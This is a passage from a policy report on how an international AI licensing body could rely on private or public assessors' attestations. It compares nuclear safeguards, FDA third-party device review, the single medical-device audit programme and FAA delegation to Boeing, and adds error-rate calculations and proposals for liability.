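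The estimate could easily be wrong. If each subject took twice as long, the all-public design would need 150 assessors. If 15 per cent of posts were vacant, as at the nuclear agency, it would need 94 posts to keep 80 people at work. Applications may also arrive in bunches. If ten came in one quarter and inspectors had 13 weeks to examine them, the design would need about 108 people at once, not counting checkpoint visits.

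The second design looks best. Public staff would decide what to examine and write the conclusions, but they could bring in specialists when they lacked particular skills or when several applications arrived together. The licensing body could choose the specialists at random from its accredited list and pay them from the levy. Some public-private cooperation of this kind already exists. In October the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry-related risks through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

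The weakness is that between applications, the specialists' most likely customers are AI developers. Liu's proposal for the United States could avoid this by giving the assessment work to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and technical staff. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The licensing body could pay for similar centres in several countries, including China, and send an inspector from a rival state to work with each one.

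## How far an international body could rely on attestations

The licensing body has to decide how much of the assessor's examination of the developer's file to repeat, whether the assessor is a private firm, a government institute or a research centre. Repeating all of it would take nearly as many inspectors as working without assessors, while repeating none of it would in effect let the assessor grant the licence. There are four main degrees of reliance between these extremes, and the body could use different ones for different claims in the same application.

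| Use of the attestation | What the licensing body does | What happens if the attestation is false |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Examines everything itself and reads the attestation for hints about where to look | The body will probably find the fault |
| Sampled evidence | Repeats part of the assessor's work and draws its own conclusion | The fault gets through if the sample misses it |
| Rebuttable presumption | Accepts the claim unless it has a specific reason for doubt | The fault gets through unless someone raises an alarm |
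| The decision itself | Treats the assessor's signature as the approval | The fault takes effect at once |

### The nuclear agency and Euratom

The IAEA and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, both inspect the nuclear plants of EU countries that have no nuclear weapons. Euratom had its own inspectors before it began working with the IAEA. For years, either the two bodies worked in joint teams or Euratom's inspectors did the work while the IAEA's watched.

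This was close to using Euratom's findings as background, and it was wasteful. Thorstensen and Chitumbo estimated in *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article in the IAEA's bulletin, that the IAEA and Euratom together took more than 600 samples in 1990, when about half as many would have been enough. The IAEA was spending 450 person-days of inspection a year at a single uranium fuel plant in Germany.

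In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on the principle of "one job, one person". At an ordinary reactor, for example, one inspector from either body could carry out a quarterly inspection for both. Euratom's staff could install and remove sealed surveillance equipment, and a device fitted to the equipment recorded its location so the IAEA could confirm where it had been. Staff from both bodies then reviewed the results together. The two bodies also shared laboratories, and each used quality checks to satisfy itself about the other's work.

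The IAEA continued to make its own judgements. Hans Blix, then its head, told the agency's board that a partnership with Euratom would be acceptable but delegating the agency's tasks to it would not. The IAEA had to have all the information it needed and reach its own conclusions. Even so, its inspection effort in these countries fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200, partly because two large plants closed. At the German fuel plant it fell from 450 to 65. The IAEA used some of the time saved to inspect the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

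An AI licensing body could share work in the same way when the job is to count chips or seal a meter. But Thorstensen and Chitumbo stress that the arrangement depended on Euratom's technical ability, including more than 30 years of experience and its own laboratories. Euratom is also a public body that plant operators do not choose. The seals and samples also mattered because they let the IAEA check Euratom's work afterwards.

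### How often the FDA repeats private reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let private firms review some medical devices since the late 1990s. A manufacturer that wants to sell a low- or moderate-risk device, such as certain types of X-ray system, can take its application to an accredited firm first. The firm judges whether the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market and sends the FDA its recommendation with the full file. The FDA then has 30 days to decide.

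If the firm has done good work, an FDA supervisor should need to read only the firm's review memo. But for many types of device, FDA staff routinely reviewed the whole file again, which defeated the purpose. In 2018 the FDA set a goal that by the end of September 2021 at least 85 per cent of these files would need no substantive second review.

The best available indication of progress is how often the FDA put a file on hold to ask for more information, which usually goes with a second review. The FDA's *MDUFA IV Independent Assessment Final Report*, by the consulting firm Booz Allen, gives these figures:

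| Fiscal year | Files put on hold |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 57% |
| 2019 | 44% |
| 2020 | 35% |

That is a real improvement, but a year before the deadline the share was still more than twice the 15 per cent the goal allowed for second reviews. Many of the problems were minor, and FDA staff often needed only a clarification or a better explanation, not new data.

More recent figures in the FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) raise a different concern. Between October 2022 and March 2026, the private firms recommended clearance in all 233 cases that had reached a conclusion. The FDA cleared 203 of these devices and refused 9, so it disagreed with the private firm in about 4 per cent of the cases it decided. Manufacturers withdrew most of the other 21.

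When an assessor approves every application, the FDA learns very little from its recommendation alone. A perfect approval rate does not prove leniency, however, and neither does the notified bodies' low refusal rate. An AI assessor should have to report the applications that developers abandon during assessment, so that the licensing body can tell a strict assessor from one that approves everything.

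The FDA's plan for reducing second reviews borrowed "skip-lot" sampling from factory quality control. The FDA would begin by repeating every review from a new private reviewer. After a set number of good results, it would accept several reviews before checking another, and the gaps between checks would lengthen as the reviewer's record grew. If a check found bad work, the FDA could go back to repeating every review.

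This is a sensible way to earn trust, but it needs a steady supply of cases. Two firms handled 226 of the 233 cases, and the other seven accredited firms each completed fewer than five a year. AI assessors would have the same difficulty. If five firms shared 20 licence applications a year equally, even a requirement of ten good results would take each firm two and a half years to meet. By then the first results would concern much older models. The FDA's draft agreement with the device industry, *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, still lists ending routine second reviews as an objective.

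### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) comes closest to what an international AI licence would need, because several governments use the same private assessor's report. Its members are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. An accredited firm audits a manufacturer's quality system once, against an international standard and the rules of each country where the manufacturer sells. By early 2026 the programme covered more than 7,300 sites. *Using MDSAP in reliance* (Ishibashi, 2026) reports 31,426 audits between January 2018 and May 2025.

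The manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, but the regulators jointly decide which auditing firms may do the work. They visit each firm's offices and watch three of its audits before they fully recognise it, then return every year. During these watched audits, officials may not help the auditors or question the manufacturer, because they are there to judge the audit. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), the auditor decides whether to certify the manufacturer, and each regulator then decides independently what to do with the report.

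Countries use the audit reports differently. Canada relies on the programme most, and requires every manufacturer with a Canadian device licence to take part, according to Health Canada's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*. Brazil uses the reports to grant the manufacturing certificates it requires for its two highest risk classes. The United States can exempt a participating factory from routine inspections, but it still sends its own inspectors if it suspects a problem. It can also ask the auditor to follow up a whistleblower's complaint.

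South Korea, an affiliate of the programme, has the clearest rule for setting a presumption aside. Its regulator normally reads the audit report instead of visiting the factory, and in 2025 it waived 40 initial visits this way. But the auditors grade each fault, and the regulator inspects the factory itself if they find one fault of grade 5 or two of grade 4. An AI licensing body could adopt this rule with little change. One grave finding or two serious ones would end the presumption for the whole application, without any argument over whether the doubt was strong enough.

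The programme is encouraging, but its reports concern how a factory works, and regulators can recall a device that turns out to be faulty, which they could not do with stolen model weights. The five members are also on reasonably good terms, and neither China nor Russia belongs. Regulators in rival countries would probably insist on repeating more of the assessors' work.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

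Regulators sometimes let others make decisions for them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has delegated parts of aircraft certification for decades, and from 2009 a unit inside Boeing could approve many design details on its behalf. Boeing employed, paid and managed the unit's members. When one of them found that a system met the rules, the finding counted as the FAA's own. The FAA still made the final decision on whether to certify the aircraft, and it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017.

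The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on readings from a single sensor. In October 2018, faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

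A 2019 review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's, concluded that the FAA had known too little about the MCAS software to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing at the start of the project, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. In the meantime Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful, so that it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and could act at low speeds. Boeing did not send the FAA's certification engineers a revised safety assessment that explained the change.

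The Boeing employees who represented the FAA should have closed this gap. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

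Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer chooses for this role. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines, and the employees may speak to the FAA directly. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, including any that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react to a critical new feature before it delegates approval of that feature.

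The law kept delegation, however, and Boeing still pays its delegates. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final sign-offs on individual new planes, another power it had taken from the company. Boeing and the FAA issue these certificates in alternate weeks, which gives the FAA a regular supply of planes to compare.

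*Certified Safe*, which models its AI scheme on FAA certification, calls the FAA's process remarkably successful. As evidence, it cites a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That record is excellent, but it excludes the 346 people who died in two crashes of the FAA-certified Boeing 737 MAX, because both happened abroad. Indonesia and Ethiopia had relied on the American certificate, as most countries do. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. The European regulator then did its own review, including test flights, before letting the plane fly again.

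Two safeguards for an AI licence follow from the Boeing case. A developer's employees should never sign on the licensing body's behalf, whatever rules protect them. When a developer changes something important, such as how many tasks a model may carry out without human approval, the licensing body should take back any decision it has delegated about that feature. The FAA instead delegated more while Boeing was making the software more dangerous.

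### How many bad applications would get through

A simple example shows how much depends on the assessor. Suppose developers submit 100 applications and 10 of them are deficient. A careful assessor catches 90 per cent of the deficient ones and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the sound ones. It therefore passes 1 deficient application and 85.5 sound ones on average, and the share of its passes that are deficient is:

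1 ÷ (1 + 85.5) = 1.2%

Now suppose pressure from clients cuts the assessor's detection rate to 40 per cent. It passes 6 deficient applications instead of 1:

6 ÷ (6 + 85.5) = 6.6%

With no assessor, the deficient share would be 10 per cent. The assessor under pressure removes only about a third of that risk, even though its attestations would look just like the careful assessor's. At 20 applications a year, these 100 would take five years, during which the careful assessor would let through one deficient application and the assessor under pressure would let through six.

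The licensing body could add back-checks. Assume that its staff find 80 per cent of the faults in any file they re-examine and never fail a sound application. It could instead require a second assessor to pass every file. The second assessor is as good or as bad as the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. If *m* is each assessor's chance of missing a fault and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both miss it is:

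*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Two careful assessors each miss a fault 10 per cent of the time (*m* = 0.1). The chance that both miss it is 1 per cent if their errors are unrelated, and 5.5 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The table applies the same correlation to their mistakes about sound applications, and shows the share of approved applications that would be deficient.

| Arrangement | Careful assessors | Assessors under pressure |
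|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| One assessor, with back-checks on 20% of passes | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| One assessor, with back-checks on every pass | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Two assessors with unrelated errors | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Two assessors with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.7% | 5.4% |

Back-checking one pass in five catches few faults directly and is mainly useful as a deterrent, for the reasons given in the discussion of penalties. If the threat of a back-check turned the assessor under pressure into a careful one, the share would fall from 6.6 to 1.0 per cent.

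A second assessor adds much less when both firms have the same weaknesses. Two AI assessors would probably use many of the same tests and forecasting methods, and a model that can fool one firm's tests may well fool the other's. The licensing body should therefore choose a second assessor with different methods, even if another firm has a slightly better score. Using two assessors would also mean accepting more false alarms. One assessor would wrongly fail 4.5 of the 90 sound applications, while two with unrelated errors would wrongly fail almost 9 between them.

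The least certain number in the example is the 10 deficient applications, because nobody knows the real figure. If 30 of the 100 were deficient, 4.3 per cent of the applications passed by the careful assessor would be deficient, as would 21.3 per cent of those passed by the other assessor. A licensing body could therefore know exactly how skilled its assessor was and still badly misjudge how far to trust a pass.

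### Why a good record proves little

Experience would be the natural way to find out which assessors deserve trust, but AI assessors will have little of it. Suppose a firm has signed 20 attestations and none has turned out to be false. If its true failure rate were *f*, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be (1 − *f*)²⁰. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a record is:

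1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

At 95 per cent confidence, a firm with a perfect record over 20 attestations could still have a failure rate of nearly 14 per cent, or about one in seven. It would need 59 successes in a row to bring the upper limit down to 5 per cent, and 299 to bring it down to 1 per cent. A firm that handled four applications a year would take about 15 years to reach 59 and 75 years to reach 299.

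Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that every failure is discovered. If only half are, the limit for the firm with 20 attestations rises to about 28 per cent. The calculation also gives old and new work equal weight, although an assessor that was good at testing last year's models may be poor at testing this year's.

The licensing body could learn faster by keeping records on individual claims instead of whole applications. If each file contained 30 claims that someone could recheck, 20 files would supply 600 results. If all 600 claims proved correct, the upper limit on the error rate for a single claim would be 0.5 per cent. The true limit would be higher, since a careless team is likely to make several mistakes in the same file. The body would still learn a lot about how well a firm counts chips and tests passwords, but little about its forecasts, because each file contains only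 a few. For those, it would have to rely on proficiency tests and reading the assessor's reasoning.

### Matching reliance to the claim

Two things should decide how far the licensing body relies on an attestation. One is whether someone else can check the claim cheaply and soon. The other is whether anyone could undo the harm if the claim were false. For the hypothetical developer's application, the result might look like this:

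| Claim | If the claim is false | Suitable reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The three former contractors' accounts are now closed | Someone can close them later, if no one has used them | The decision itself |
| The chips and calculations in the compute plan are correct | The run may be larger than the licence allows, but power readings should reveal it | Rebuttable presumption |
| There are no undeclared training runs | A dangerous model may already exist | Sampled evidence, with records from electricity suppliers |
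| The weights are secure | A thief may copy them, and no one can get them back | Sampled evidence, with a fresh attack on the defences before training |
| The previous model's test scores are accurate | The forecast for the new model starts from a wrong figure | Sampled evidence, with some tests rerun |
| The forecasting method is reasonable | The new model may be more capable than its security can handle | Background |
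| The safeguards are adequate | The result could be a catastrophe | None, because no assessor should attest to this |

The attestation that the contractors' accounts were closed qualifies for the highest degree of reliance only because the rest of the security assessment would expose a wider problem. If investigators found that a contractor had used an account after leaving, the matter would go to the licensing body at once.

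This leaves the licensing body with the hardest work, where it most needs help. The assessor's report still helps, because a forecast is much quicker to judge once an assessor has analysed it and marked its weak assumptions. The licensing body would need perhaps a dozen specialists for forecasts and safeguards instead of a full inspectorate. If it could not hire that many, it should approve fewer runs rather than rely more heavily on attestations.

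The scheme should start with stricter rules than those in the table. For the first two or three years, the licensing body could treat every attestation as background or sampled evidence, then relax the rules for particular claims as its back-check results come in. When a new generation of models or a new kind of data centre appears, the affected claims should return to the stricter treatment.

Secrecy may prevent some of this. Under the design that Trager and colleagues prefer, other countries would have to accept the home regulator's decision on each licence as final, much as Ethiopia accepted the FAA's. The international organisation could reduce the danger by examining a sample of each regulator's completed cases, with trade secrets removed, and by watching some assessments, as the device regulators do. It could also let other states demand a review after a serious incident, giving them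 an alternative to banning the developer's products.

### Who answers for a false attestation

People harmed by a licensed model would probably fail if they sued the body that licensed it. International organisations usually have immunity in national courts. In 2010 United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people, and in 2016 an American appeals court rejected the victims' lawsuit because the UN was immune. National regulators often have similar protection. In 1984 the US Supreme Court barred claims against the American government over a fire on a Boeing 707 that its aviation regulator had certified. The regulator had only spot-checked the manufacturer's work, and the court held that the law protected the regulator's choice of how much to check.

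Without immunity, any country's courts could punish a licensing body, which would soon be afraid to refuse anyone a licence. But if the body cannot be sued, the treaty has to make someone else pay any damages.

The developer should be liable first, because it wrote the file, controls the model and keeps the profits. Treaties on nuclear accidents already make a plant's operator liable without proof of negligence and require it to carry insurance. An AI licence could impose the same terms, and should state that an attestation is no defence. Otherwise, paying an assessor could be a cheap way for a developer to avoid liability.

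An assessor should be liable for negligence, as French courts decided over the PIP implants and a Genoa court over the Red Sea ferry. It should be liable only for the claims it attested to, and its liability for honest mistakes should be capped at the amount of insurance the scheme requires. Without a cap, small specialist firms would leave the field. The cap should not protect an assessor that knowingly signed a false statement, and an assessor that worked carefully but was deceived by a forged record should owe nothing.

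An accreditor affects every attestation its assessors sign, but it should be liable only for its own failures, such as leaving a firm on the approved list after learning that the firm had invented test results. Holding it liable for each of its assessors' mistakes would make it another insurer. If the licensing body is also the accreditor, its immunity could block even complaints about its own failures. The treaty should create a tribunal that can hear complaints against the licensing body and award compensation from a fund, which the levy on developers could finance. The tribunal could also hear complaints that the licensing body ignored an assessor's warning. To make such cases possible, the body would have to record how far it relied on the attestation for each claim.

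The developer's home state should pay whatever the developer and its insurers cannot. There is a precedent in space law, where a 1972 treaty makes a state liable for damage on the ground from any object it launches, even if a private company owns the object. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. A similar rule for AI would give each government a financial reason to be strict with its leading developer. Governments with large AI industries would resist an unlimited guarantee, so it would probably need a cap, but even a capped guarantee would be worth more to victims than a claim against a bankrupt company.

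Suppose thieves use a former contractor's account to steal the hypothetical developer's weights, and the stolen model causes $3 billion of damage. The assessor had attested that former contractors' accounts were closed but had not tested any of them. The developer and its insurers pay $2 billion, which is all they have. The assessor's insurance pays $100 million, and the assessor loses its accreditation. The home state pays the remaining $900 million and can try to recover some of it from anyone who lied. The state should pay early and argue with the others afterwards about who owes what, so that the victims do not wait as long as the women with PIP implants did.
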